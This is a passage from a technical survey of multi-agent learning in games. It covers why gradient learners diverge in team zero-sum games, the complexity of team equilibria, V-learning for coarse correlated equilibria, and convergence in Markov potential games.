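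| Solution in the canyon game | How the pursuers randomise | Chance of a catch | Cost of finding such a solution in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst Nash equilibrium | Separately | 0 | An approximate Nash equilibrium takes time polynomial in 1/ε against one opponent |
| Team-maxmin equilibrium | Separately | 1/4 | NP-hard |
| Team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device | With a shared signal | 1/2 | A linear program over joint actions in one-shot games, NP-hard in many games with several moves |

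The device makes a one-shot game easy to solve only relative to the size of its reward table, which can be large: five teammates with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Games with several moves and private information, such as bridge, are harder because teammates can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot tell each other their cards during play. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* reports that efficient algorithms exist when teammates' information does not differ much.

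Some teams cannot use a shared random signal to coordinate. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2023) mentions cases where opponents can see the signal and cases where players do not know in advance who shares their interests. It argues that no single solution concept suits every team game, and studies Nash equilibrium for settings like these.

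### Why learners spiral away from the equilibrium

Kalogiannis and colleagues tested learning on a version of team matching pennies with two players on each side. In this version, a team that agrees while the other is split wins only ω, a number between 0 and 1. The table gives team A's reward, and team B gets the negative.

| | Team B: both heads | Team B: split | Team B: both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
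| **Team A: both heads** | 1 | ω | −1 |
| **Team A: split** | −ω | 0 | −ω |
| **Team A: both tails** | −1 | ω | 1 |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If everyone plays heads, team B loses 1, and either of its players can cut the loss to ω by switching to tails. The other then switches too, and team B wins 1. Now team A's players have the same incentives. The only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins. (With ω = 1 the first switch gains nothing, so everyone playing heads becomes an equilibrium, though team B would win if both its players switched.)

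A short calculation shows what gradient learning does near the equilibrium. Let u₁ and u₂ be the amounts by which team A's probabilities of heads exceed one half, and v₁ and v₂ the same for team B. Team A's average reward is then

(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂) + 2ω(u₁u₂ − v₁v₂).

The first term is ordinary matching pennies between the teams, and the second rewards each team for agreeing. With step size h, each player follows the gradient of its own team's reward:

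u₁ ← u₁ + h[(v₁ + v₂) + 2ωu₂]

v₁ ← v₁ + h[−(u₁ + u₂) + 2ωv₂]

The updates for u₂ and v₂ have the same form. Adding and subtracting teammates' updates separates the motion into two parts. If U = u₁ + u₂ and V = v₁ + v₂, then

U ← U + h(2ωU + 2V) and V ← V + h(2ωV − 2U),

while each difference between teammates, such as u₁ − u₂, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ωh per step. Teammates therefore become more alike while the two teams spiral outward together. When one player leans toward heads, its teammate does better by leaning the same way, and this feedback drives both of them away from one half.

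With ω = 1/2 and h = 0.1, the distance of (U, V) from zero grows by about 12% per step, so a deviation of 0.001 grows a thousandfold in about 62 steps. Players in the circling game described earlier also spiralled outward under gradient play, but only because the steps had a finite size. In this game, the players would move outward even with infinitesimal steps.

The difference from two-player zero-sum games comes from the number of players. Each player's reward is linear in its own probabilities, so near an equilibrium where everyone randomises, the rates at which deviations grow or shrink must sum to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game every rate is zero, so play only rotates around the equilibrium, and optimistic or extra-gradient updates can damp the rotation. Teammates affect each other's gradients in the same direction, so their effects do not cancel. In this game two rates are −2ω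 and the other two are 2ω, so deviations grow in two directions.

Kalogiannis and colleagues proved that gradient descent-ascent, its optimistic version, extra-gradient, and an optimistic form of multiplicative weights all fail on this game for every ω between 0 and 1. If the step sizes are small enough, the starting points from which any of these methods converges have volume zero. With ω = 1/2 and h = 0.1, extra-gradient still moves U and V outward by about 10% per step.

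The theorem's proof that extra-gradient fails covers only step sizes below ω/2, and larger ones can work. For example, when ω = 0.05, the repulsion is weak, and a step size of 0.2 makes the method's correction strong enough to shrink the deviations by about 4% per iteration. However, a learner that does not know ω has no obvious way to choose a step size that works.

A more general result holds for plain gradient descent-ascent. Suppose every player uses all its actions at an equilibrium. If one player's switch to a single action would make some teammate prefer some of its own actions over others, gradient descent-ascent with small steps almost never converges to that equilibrium. Except in games with coincidental ties in the rewards, every equilibrium in which players randomise meets this condition.

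Averaging the policies did not help either. In a variant with slightly different rewards, the average policies of all four methods settled at points that were not Nash equilibria. Optimism and extra-gradient did reach an equilibrium in another team game, where two simple generators are trained to imitate data from two clusters and two discriminators are trained to detect the imitations. Gradient descent-ascent failed in that game.

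Kalogiannis and colleagues borrowed a correction from control theory. Let z stand for all the players' policies and g(z) for the gradient directions they follow. Each player also keeps a slowly moving reference point, and θ stands for all of these together:

z ← z + h[g(z) + k(z − θ)]

θ ← θ + hp(z − θ)

The number k is negative, so the extra term pulls the players toward θ, and p is small and positive. If the players spiral outward with growth rate a and rotation rate b, k must be below −a for the pull to overcome the growth. The players then settle near θ, and θ drifts after them. θ drifts toward the equilibrium only if k is above −(a² + b²)/a, so a pull that is too strong also fails. In team matching pennies, a = 2ω and b = 2, so any k between −5 and −1 works when ω = 1/2. Kalogiannis and colleagues reached the equilibrium in an experiment with k = −1.1 and p = 0.3.

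If an equilibrium repels learners in several directions, one value of k must satisfy both limits for every direction. No value works if one direction has no rotation, because the two limits then coincide. The method can therefore stop learners from spiralling away from an equilibrium, but not from moving away in a straight line. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that replacing k and p with more general matrices can stabilise any equilibrium that meets a mild regularity condition, but choosing those matrices may require knowing the equilibrium. All these guarantees are local, meaning they apply only to learners that start close enough to the equilibrium.

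It is also debatable whether the players should want this stability. Both teams average 0 at the equilibrium, but team A would average ω/2 if both its members switched to heads. The method keeps each team at a point its members would leave if they could coordinate.

### Why a single opponent helps

If one of the teams has only one player, the problem becomes much easier. For any fixed team policies x, that opponent faces a single-agent problem with a reward that is linear in its own probabilities. Let φ(x) be the team's loss when the opponent plays its best reply. The team can try to minimise this single function, so the argument that works for gradient descent applies again.

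The function φ has kinks where the opponent's best reply changes, and its slope need not approach zero near a minimum. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* therefore uses a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope:

φ_λ(x) = min over x′ of [φ(x′) + |x − x′|²/(2λ)].

This serves as a potential function for a natural gradient method, which reaches an approximate stationary point of φ in time polynomial in 1/ε.

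A stationary point gives only the team's policies, and an arbitrary best reply by the opponent may not form an equilibrium with them. Suppose each pursuer goes north or south with equal probability. North and south are then equally good for the prey, but if it always went north, each pursuer would prefer to go north too. The pursuers have no reason to change their policies only if the prey also chooses each direction with equal probability. The paper proves that some mixture of the opponent's best replies forms an equilibrium with the team's policies at any stationary point, and that a linear program finds it. Von Stengel and Koller had proved this only for the team's best policies, which are NP-hard to find.

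The method may still find a poor equilibrium. Suppose both pursuers start out 99% likely to go north. The prey escapes to the south almost every time, and the slope of φ is only about 0.01, so an algorithm with a loose tolerance would stop there, at an approximate Nash equilibrium that gives the team almost no reward.

The argument fails when there is a second opponent. In team matching pennies, if team A tosses fair coins, team B's best joint replies are both heads and both tails. A single opponent could complete an equilibrium by playing each half the time, but two opponents randomizing independently cannot produce this mixture because their choices would differ half the time.

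*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* extends the result for one opponent to games with states. In each round of its algorithm, IPGmax, each team member independently takes a policy gradient step, and then the opponent computes its best reply to the team's new policies. After enough rounds, a linear program produces the opponent's final policy. The proof is harder than for one-shot games because the opponent's policy also changes which states the players visit, so the value is no longer linear in that policy. The opponent's equilibrium policy comes from the Lagrange multipliers of the team's optimisation problem, which measure how tightly each constraint binds.

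The running time is polynomial in the number of states, in 1/ε, in 1/(1 − γ), and in the sum of the players' numbers of actions. Ten teammates with five actions each contribute 50 to that sum, but treating them as one player would produce almost ten million joint actions. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum Markov games and Markov potential games as special cases. It also holds if the teammates' rewards differ, as long as a potential function tracks them.

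This algorithm is one of the few that efficiently find stationary Nash equilibria in Markov games with both shared and opposed interests. It differs considerably from independent learning, because the opponent must solve a full single-agent problem in every round. It also represents policies as tables, not neural networks. In 2024, Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas strengthened the result with a method that learns from sampled play. The method uses the fact that the opponent's value, although not concave in its policy, is linear in how often that policy leads to each state and action.

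### Two against one and two against two

Finding an equilibrium to very high accuracy is harder, even against one opponent. Potential games are a special case in which the opponent has nothing to do, and finding an equilibrium in them is already CLS-hard when there are many players. With two teammates and an idle opponent, the problem is trivial, since the team can pick the largest entry in its reward table. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that with an active opponent, the problem is CLS-complete even for two teammates.

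Anagnostides and colleagues start their proof from a known CLS-complete problem, in which two players share a symmetric reward table and the task is to find an equilibrium where both use the same policy. This is hard because the policies must be equal, and the proof uses the opponent to enforce that requirement. The opponent can bet that one teammate plays a given action more often than the other, or it can abstain for a fixed reward. A bet beats abstaining only if the two probabilities differ by more than ε. If they differ by much more than that, the opponent bets, and either teammate can cancel the bet by copying the other. In equilibrium, therefore, the teammates' policies almost match, the opponent nearly always abstains, and the teammates play the original game.

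A game of two against one, with two actions per player, can have a single Nash equilibrium that uses irrational probabilities. In one such game, one of the probabilities is (3 − √3)/6, about 0.21.

The complexity of games with several players on both sides took longer to settle. Theorists approached them through polymatrix games, in which each player's reward is the sum of separate two-player games with the others. When every pair of players either shares a reward or is directly opposed, finding an equilibrium was already known to be PPAD-hard with three teams. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, proved CLS-hardness with two teams when the players on one side do not interact with each other. Anagnostides and colleagues then proved that finding an equilibrium in which both teams play alike is PPAD-complete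 in three-against-three games that treat the teams alike. In June 2026, *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* extended this result to teams of two, without requiring the teams to play alike.

| Players on each side | Complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium | Error at which this holds | Time polynomial in 1/ε? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial | None (exact) | Yes |
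| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small | Yes |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | One over a polynomial | No, unless P = PPAD |

The 2026 proof adapts Bernasconi and Castiglioni's circuit construction, in which the distance between the two sides' numbers encodes a bit. A team game cannot contain squared distances, because each player's reward must be linear in its own probabilities. The proof therefore gives each side a second copy of its numbers and multiplies the difference between the two sides' first copies by the difference between their second copies. If one side's two copies differ, an opposing player can profit by betting on the largest difference between them, much as in the game of two against one.

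The resulting objective contains products of three variables, each controlled by a different player on the same team, so that team would need at least three players. The next step rewrites each product as a sum of seven cubes and approximates each cube with a set of tangent lines. An additional player has an incentive to choose the tangent line that fits best at the current point. The objective then contains only products of two variables.

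Finally, the proof assigns all of a side's choices to each of two players. A product of two variables on the same side can then be written as one player's probability times its teammate's. A side game similar to matching pennies makes each player divide its probability evenly among the choices assigned to it. Writing products this way requires more than one player on each side, because a single player's reward cannot contain products of its own probabilities.

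The paper offers this hardness as an explanation for the failures that Kalogiannis and colleagues found. The hardness explains them only in part, because team matching pennies has an obvious equilibrium in which every player flips a fair coin. The theorem is about games with many actions. Unless P equals PPAD, it implies that no correction can quickly reach an accurate equilibrium in all of them.

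The theorem also doesn't settle whether the problem stays hard when the players accept a fixed error, such as 1% of the reward range. The first stage of the proof needs an error below n⁻³⁹, where n is the number of variables in one of the problems it encodes. For n = 10, that is 10⁻³⁹. Rubinstein's hardness result for fixed errors covers two players with separate rewards. Nobody has extended it to zero-sum games between teams of a fixed size, so a fast algorithm may still exist for finding approximate equilibria between two teams of two.

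## Can agents be guaranteed to reach a weaker kind of equilibrium?

The hardness results so far concern Nash equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by committing in advance to a fixed alternative, is much easier to reach. In a one-shot game, agents reach one if they all run a standard no-regret rule, whatever their interests. Agents can also learn such an equilibrium in a Markov game from a moderate number of episodes, but their policies must then depend on time or history, and the agents usually need to share a random signal when they play.

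### Why low regret leads to equilibrium in one-shot games

Suppose the agents play a one-shot game T times, and let aᵗ be the joint action in round t. Let z be the record of play, which gives each round's joint action a weight of 1/T. If agent i's regret after T rounds is at most R, then for every fixed action b,

(1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ)] ≤ R/T,

where uᵢ is agent i's reward and a₋ᵢᵗ stands for the other agents' actions in round t. The left side is exactly what agent i would gain by committing to b while the others follow a draw from z. If every agent's regret is at most R, no agent can gain more than R/T in this way, so z is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with error R/T.

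This proof needs no potential function or contraction, and it holds for any number of agents, however their rewards are related. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent with N actions learns after each round what each action would have earned. Multiplicative weights then keeps its expected regret over T rounds below √(T ln N / 2). With ten actions, expected regret per round falls below 0.01 after about 11,500 rounds, regardless of the number of opponents.

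### What goes wrong when there are states

In principle, the same argument covers Markov games, because an agent can treat each complete policy as a single action. But with ten states, ten steps and five actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁷⁰. The agent would have to keep a score for each one.

The alternative is to run a small no-regret learner in every state, but regret is then harder to control because an agent following a different policy would have visited different states, where the others' policies were also changing. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) describes this as a central obstacle to reusing the argument from one-shot games.

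If an agent faces an arbitrary opponent whose actions it cannot see, guaranteeing low regret takes a number of episodes exponential in the episode's length, as Liu, Luo and colleagues recount in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026). Their algorithm avoids this exponential dependence by using a weaker benchmark based on the game's equilibrium value. Against this benchmark, its regret over K episodes grows only as √K.

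Reaching an equilibrium may require less than this, because each agent only has to do well against others that run the same algorithm. The agents may not even need low regret during training if they can construct an equilibrium from their records afterwards.

### How V-learning works

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, took this second route. Their algorithm is for games with a fixed number of steps H per episode and rewards between 0 and 1. For every state s and step h, each agent keeps a value estimate V(s, h), a count of its visits, and a policy. It also runs a separate bandit learner there, meaning a no-regret rule that sees the reward only of the action it took. The value estimates start at the highest possible total, and the policies start out uniform. At each step, every agent does the following:

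1. It draws an action from its policy for the current state and step, and observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves V(s, h) toward r + V(s′, h + 1), plus a small bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. The bonus keeps the estimates optimistic, which encourages exploration.
3. It passes r + V(s′, h + 1) to the bandit learner as the reward for the action, and the learner adjusts the policy.

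On visit number t, the agent moves its estimate a fraction (H + 1)/(H + t) of the way to the new target. This gives recent visits more weight than a plain average would, which is useful because the targets from early visits relied on poor estimates of later values. After many visits with H = 10, the latest tenth get about 69% of the weight.

No agent observes the others' actions. If the others change their policies, an agent sees only a change in the rewards for its own actions, and the bandit learner's guarantee holds even if rewards change arbitrarily. The number of visits the learner needs therefore grows with the agent's own number of actions. With ten agents and ten actions each, a Q-table over joint actions would have 10¹⁰ entries per state and step, while V-learning keeps one value and ten probabilities per agent.

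The proof works backward from the last step, where each state is a one-shot game and the argument about regret applies directly. At any earlier step, the most an agent can gain by deviating from then on is its learner's regret in the current state plus the average of what it could gain from the next step on. These regrets add up over the steps, so if no learner's average regret exceeds 0.1 and H is 10, no agent can gain more than 1 over the episode.

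To play the equilibrium, the agents reuse their policies from training. They first draw a past episode at random. In the current state, they pick one of the visits made to that state at the same step before that episode, with recent visits more likely, and use the policies they had then. In the next state, they repeat the procedure, starting from the episode of the visit they picked. All agents must pick the same visits, so they need a shared random seed, which one message before play can provide. They also have to store their past policies, and the resulting policy depends on the history of states.

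### How many episodes this takes

Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states and A is the size of the largest single action set. With ten steps, ten states, ten actions per agent and an error of 1 out of a possible total reward of 10, this comes to ten million episodes, however many agents there are. The best earlier method, which was centralised, needed about H⁴S²/ε² episodes multiplied by the product of the sizes of all the agents' action sets. In the same example with ten agents, that is 10¹⁶ episodes. Any algorithm needs at least about H³SA/ε² episodes, so V-learning is within a factor of H² of the best possible.

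Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, independently obtained a bound of the same order for coarse correlated equilibrium. For the stricter correlated equilibrium, their bound is H⁶SA²/ε², compared with H⁵SA²/ε² for V-learning with a different bandit learner. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which an agent's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as the total catch in a fishery. Its bound has the same form as V-learning's, so the extra structure has not yet reduced the number of episodes guaranteed to be enough.

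Agents can converge in fewer updates if they have better information. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, assume that each agent can look up the expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of its actions, given the others' current policies. Their agents use an optimistic form of multiplicative weights, which uses the latest rewards to predict the next ones. The predictions are accurate because all the agents change their policies gradually, so the error after T updates is of order (log T)/T. The previous best rate was (log T)⁵/T, and a rule designed for arbitrary opponents achieves only about 1/√T.

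The constants in this guarantee are large. Yorulmaz and Basar tested the method on nine random games with two agents, two states, two actions and two steps, and the error fell at the predicted rate. But for games of this size, their bound takes about 5.7 million updates to drop below 2, the highest total reward an agent can get. The bound also counts only updates, so it excludes the episodes needed to estimate the rewards and probabilities from play.

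### Why the policies must depend on time

In an infinite discounted game, a designer usually wants stationary policies, but requiring them makes even coarse correlated equilibria hard to find. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proves that finding a stationary one is PPAD-hard even with two players, a constant discount factor and a constant error. The problem stays PPAD-hard when the players take turns, with only one acting in each state. There are then no simultaneous choices to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is in effect a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find.

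Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, found that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium stays PPAD-complete when one player controls all the transitions and both affect the rewards. Correlating actions can matter in these games, so the difficulty does not come only from turn-taking. Requiring a stationary policy makes the problem circular, because the right policy in a state depends on the values of later states, which depend on the same policy.

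Time-dependent policies remove the circularity. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 1% of the reward range, the agents can ignore everything after about 46 steps and solve the game backward from that step.

| What the joint policy depends on | Computing an equilibrium of a known game | Learning one from play |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Current state and step number | Polynomial | Polynomial, with shared randomness |
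| History of play | Polynomial | Polynomial, with a shared seed when the agents play |

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* introduced SPoCMAR, the algorithm behind the learning result in the second row. Farina and colleagues describe an easier case, in which one player controls the transitions and a random seed at the start of play can select a stationary policy for each player. No-regret learning then efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. The problem becomes hard again if the recommendations may depend only on the current state.

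### Independent learners cannot all have low regret

V-learning's guarantee covers the replay after training, but not how well the agents do while they learn. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that, under standard assumptions about PPAD, no efficient algorithm gives every agent low regret when all of them run it independently. The result covers two agents whose policies depend only on the state and step, and three agents with any policies. It holds even if a central computer knows the whole game and chooses everyone's policies.

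If every agent has low regret over T episodes, replaying the policies from a randomly chosen episode gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. In each episode, the agents randomise independently. Foster and colleagues build a Markov game that, roughly speaking, repeats a hard one-shot game many times within an episode. A deviating agent can watch the others' early moves to work out which of the T sets of policies they are replaying, then best respond to them. Working this out takes a number of steps that grows only with log T. But in an equilibrium no deviation gains much, so the agents must already be close to best responding to one another's independent policies. Their policies are therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium of the hard one-shot game.

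This argument applies to the policies that the agents use during training, so those policies cannot guarantee every agent low regret unless PPAD equals P. It does not apply to V-learning's replay, which picks a new past episode at every step, so a few early observations do not reveal the rest of the plan.

Foster and colleagues prove, without any such assumption, that if the game is unknown, the number of episodes must grow exponentially with the number of agents. In one-shot games, a polynomial number of rounds is enough.

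Yorulmaz and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no shared randomness. Each agent uses only its own feedback, and the average of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium even if agents may deviate to policies that depend on history. After T episodes of H steps each, the error is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 200,000 episodes with five steps and about 2 × 10¹⁰ with ten. For discounted games, the time needed to reach error ε grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but more slowly than an exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method can achieve a comparable guarantee for independent learners if End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time.

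### What such an equilibrium is worth

A coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that no sensible agent would choose. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) gave an example in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, and Boone and Mertikopoulos adapted it into the game below in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability Under Regularized Learning in Games*. The table gives player 1's reward, and player 2's reward is the same with the roles swapped.

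| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 1: D** | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A and C are like two meeting places, and B and D are the same places with a fee of 1/3. Whatever the other player does, A earns 1/3 more than B, and C earns 1/3 more than D. Suppose a signal tells both players to choose B half the time and D the other half. They always meet and always pay the fee, so each earns 2/3. A player who commits to always choosing A or always choosing C avoids the fee but misses the other player half the time, and so earns only 1/2. The players are therefore in a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though they only choose dominated actions. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to choose B would do better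 by switching to A.

Common learning rules do better than this example suggests. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in two-player games, a broad class of no-regret rules, including one that picks actions in proportion to their regret, eventually stops using strictly dominated actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos point out that agents who randomise independently cannot keep playing only the pairs (B, B) and (D, D). They prove that a set of action combinations attracts a large family of learning rules exactly when any player who leaves the set loses by doing so. The smallest such sets contain no dominated actions. These results depend on the particular rules and do not follow from the no-regret property alone.

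The no-regret guarantee also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. For any coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents could follow a script that plays its joint actions in the right proportions, and switch to multiplicative weights if anyone departs from the script. Each agent would then have no regret, whatever the others did. In the fishery table, the guarantee therefore allows an outcome where both boats fish heavily a fifth of the time and each gets a reward of 3.6. Their total of 7.2 is less than in any Nash equilibrium.

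In mixed games, V-learning's guarantee requires the agents to replay their histories with a common seed, and it covers only agents who decide whether to deviate before they learn which actions the seed selects for them. With two opposed agents, V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium in the same number of episodes, and each agent can use its own private seed.

*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows why this timing matters. Player 1 can stop and take 1.25, or enter a second stage in which both players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the rewards are reversed, and if they differ, both get nothing. If a fair shared coin picks the option for both players, entering is worth 1.5 on average to player 1, so it enters. But if player 1 sees that the coin has picked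 Stravinsky before deciding whether to enter, it expects only 1 and stops.

Their algorithm finds equilibria that remain equilibria even when each player sees its whole recommended policy in advance. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed number of players but exponential in that number, so it lacks the main advantage of V-learning.

The reply to these criticisms is that agents who learn only from experience cannot aim for anything better. In a one-shot game, an agent can achieve low regret without knowing the others' rewards, and it has a selfish reason to do so, because low regret means doing about as well as its best fixed action would have. By contrast, Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem shows that smooth rules with the same limited information cannot always reach a Nash equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore a natural, though loose, prediction for one-shot games. It is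 less natural for Markov games, where Foster and colleagues' result means that efficient independent learning does not guarantee low regret. V-learning agents reach the equilibrium only if they stop learning, agree on a seed and replay their past, and a self-interested agent may have no reason to do that.

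## Which mixed games do have convergence guarantees?

In some classes of mixed games, agents can reach a Nash equilibrium without a shared seed or a replay of their past. One such class is the adversarial team games described earlier, in which several teammates play against one opponent. Other classes restrict how agents' rewards relate, who controls the state, or how agents choose actions.

### Potential games

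In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ tracks every agent's incentives. If agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep theirs, written π₋ᵢ, then in every state s

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

Equivalently, each agent's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the others' policies. Agents can therefore harm each other a great deal through this term, but no agent can change the harm it suffers this way by changing its own policy.

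The fishery table is a potential game. Let Φ be 0 if both boats fish lightly, 1 if exactly one fishes heavily, and −1 if both do. Whenever one boat switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that boat's reward. The harbour game is also a potential game, with Φ equal to d times the number of boats that dump their waste. A potential tracks each player's incentive to switch actions, not the players' total reward. When d is 0.01 and both boats start dumping, Φ rises from 0 to 0.02 while their total reward falls from 4 to 0.02.

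*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that in these games, if all agents simultaneously follow the gradients of their own values, with policies stored as tables, they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². *Gradient play in stochastic games* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2021) obtained the same rate in parallel. Its bound grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, whereas the number of joint actions a central learner must choose among is the product of those numbers.

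As in the potential games described earlier, the proof relies on the agents' separate gradient steps together climbing a single function, Φ. Since Φ is smooth and bounded, the agents reach a stationary point, where no small change helps. In the trap game described earlier, such a point was not an equilibrium. Gradient domination rules this out for tabular policies. It bounds what an agent could gain from any change of policy by a constant times the gain predicted by its gradient. The constant depends on how much more often one policy visits a state than another does. Zhang, Ren and Li show that this makes stationary points and Nash equilibria the same in every tabular Markov game where all policies visit all states. The only part of the proof missing for such games in general is a function like Φ that the agents' steps climb together.

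The bounds are polynomial but large. For two agents with two actions each, ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, a uniformly random starting state and a potential between 0 and 1, the formula of Leonardos and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 6 × 10¹¹ steps to reach an error of 0.1. Both papers also cover agents that estimate gradients from play. In that case, the bound on the number of samples is proportional to 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64.

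The shape of Φ gives some indication of which equilibrium the agents reach, which the theorem does not establish. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that an equilibrium is a strict local maximum of Φ if any agent that deviates alone earns less, and a saddle point if every agent uses all its actions. In the fishery, if the boats fish heavily with probabilities x and y, then Φ = x + y − 3xy. At the equilibrium where both probabilities are 1/3, raising x and lowering y by the same small amount increases Φ. If the boats start with slightly different policies, the difference therefore grows until one boat earns 7 and the other 2.

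### Why a potential in every state is not enough

A Markov game may not be a Markov potential game even if the game in each state is a potential game, because the agents' actions also affect which states they visit. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states in which rewards do not depend on actions, so each state on its own has a potential. Agent A receives 2 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and agent B the reverse. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state changes if their picks differ. In state 0, agent A therefore wants the picks to match and agent B wants them to differ. The agents are in effect playing matching pennies, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium, whereas every Markov potential game has one.

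A game can also belong to the class even if the agents' rewards are opposed in one of its states. In another of their examples, two agents play a zero-sum game, and one step later each receives the reward the other just earned, scaled to cancel the discount, so their interests coincide over the two steps.

If every state has a potential and the agents' actions don't affect the transitions, the whole game has a potential. A fishery whose stock didn't depend on the catch would meet this condition, but the effect of the catch on the stock is most of what makes fisheries interesting. Some richer models also have a potential. Zhang, Ren and Li mention earlier work that found one in a standard economic model of competing fishing nations with continuous stocks. They nonetheless call having a potential a strong condition that is difficult to verify.

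*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the class to objectives that are not sums of rewards. An agent's utility can be any smooth function of how often each agent visits each state and takes each action there, provided the function is jointly concave in those frequencies. This covers agents that want to imitate an expert, explore widely, or jointly spread a patrol over a coast. It doesn't cover utilities that multiply two agents' frequencies.

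The proof of gradient domination here treats the slope of the utility at the current policy as an ordinary reward. Because the utility is concave, no deviation gains more in the real game than it would with this substitute reward, so the single-agent argument applies. In the potential case, agents need about 1/ε² iterations with exact gradients, about 1/ε⁵ samples when learning from their own play, or about 1/ε⁴ samples with a simulator that they can start in any state. If an agent's utility depends on the others' frequencies, the agents must also broadcast their estimates of those frequencies, so learning is no longer fully independent.

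Two other papers restrict how agents affect one another's states. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies agents with limited observations and decoupled dynamics. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies agents whose states evolve separately under transition probabilities they don't know.

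### Games that almost have a potential

*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how far a game is from having a potential. It uses the function Φ that best tracks the agents' incentives, and defines α as the largest remaining mismatch between the change in Φ and the change in an agent's value when that agent alone changes its policy. Every finite Markov game has some α, and a potential game has α = 0. A joint policy that maximises Φ in every state is an α-Nash equilibrium.

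Learning is less accurate than this suggests. Each gradient step raises Φ by an amount proportional to the squared change in policies, except for a slip of at most N²α, where N is the number of agents. Since Φ has a limited range C, the squared changes over T steps add up to at most about C + N²αT. This leads to a bound on the average Nash gap (here the largest gain available to any one agent) of the form

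constant × √(C/T + N²α).

More training shrinks the C/T term toward zero but does not reduce the other term. With ten agents and α = 0.0001, the maximiser of Φ is a 0.0001-equilibrium, but the guarantee for gradient learning never falls below 0.1 times the constant.

Every finite game belongs to this class, so membership is useful to a designer only if α is known to be small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, a constant Φ gives an α of at most 10. For teams whose members' rewards differ from a common reward by at most κ, Guo and colleagues prove that α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.1 and the same γ, this bound is 20, which is worse than the constant function's. Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates of α grow much more slowly with γ than the formula does, so the formula probably overestimates α.

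Their other main example is a congestion game, in which N drivers choose roads, crowded roads give lower rewards, and the drivers' choices affect the next state. The bound on α shrinks as 1/N because one driver barely affects the traffic. But the model divides each driver's reward by N, so the bound does not shrink relative to the reward a driver can receive. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies congestion games again, with algorithms for episodic play and for continuous play in which agents update at different times.

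### Games where best replies eventually lead to equilibrium

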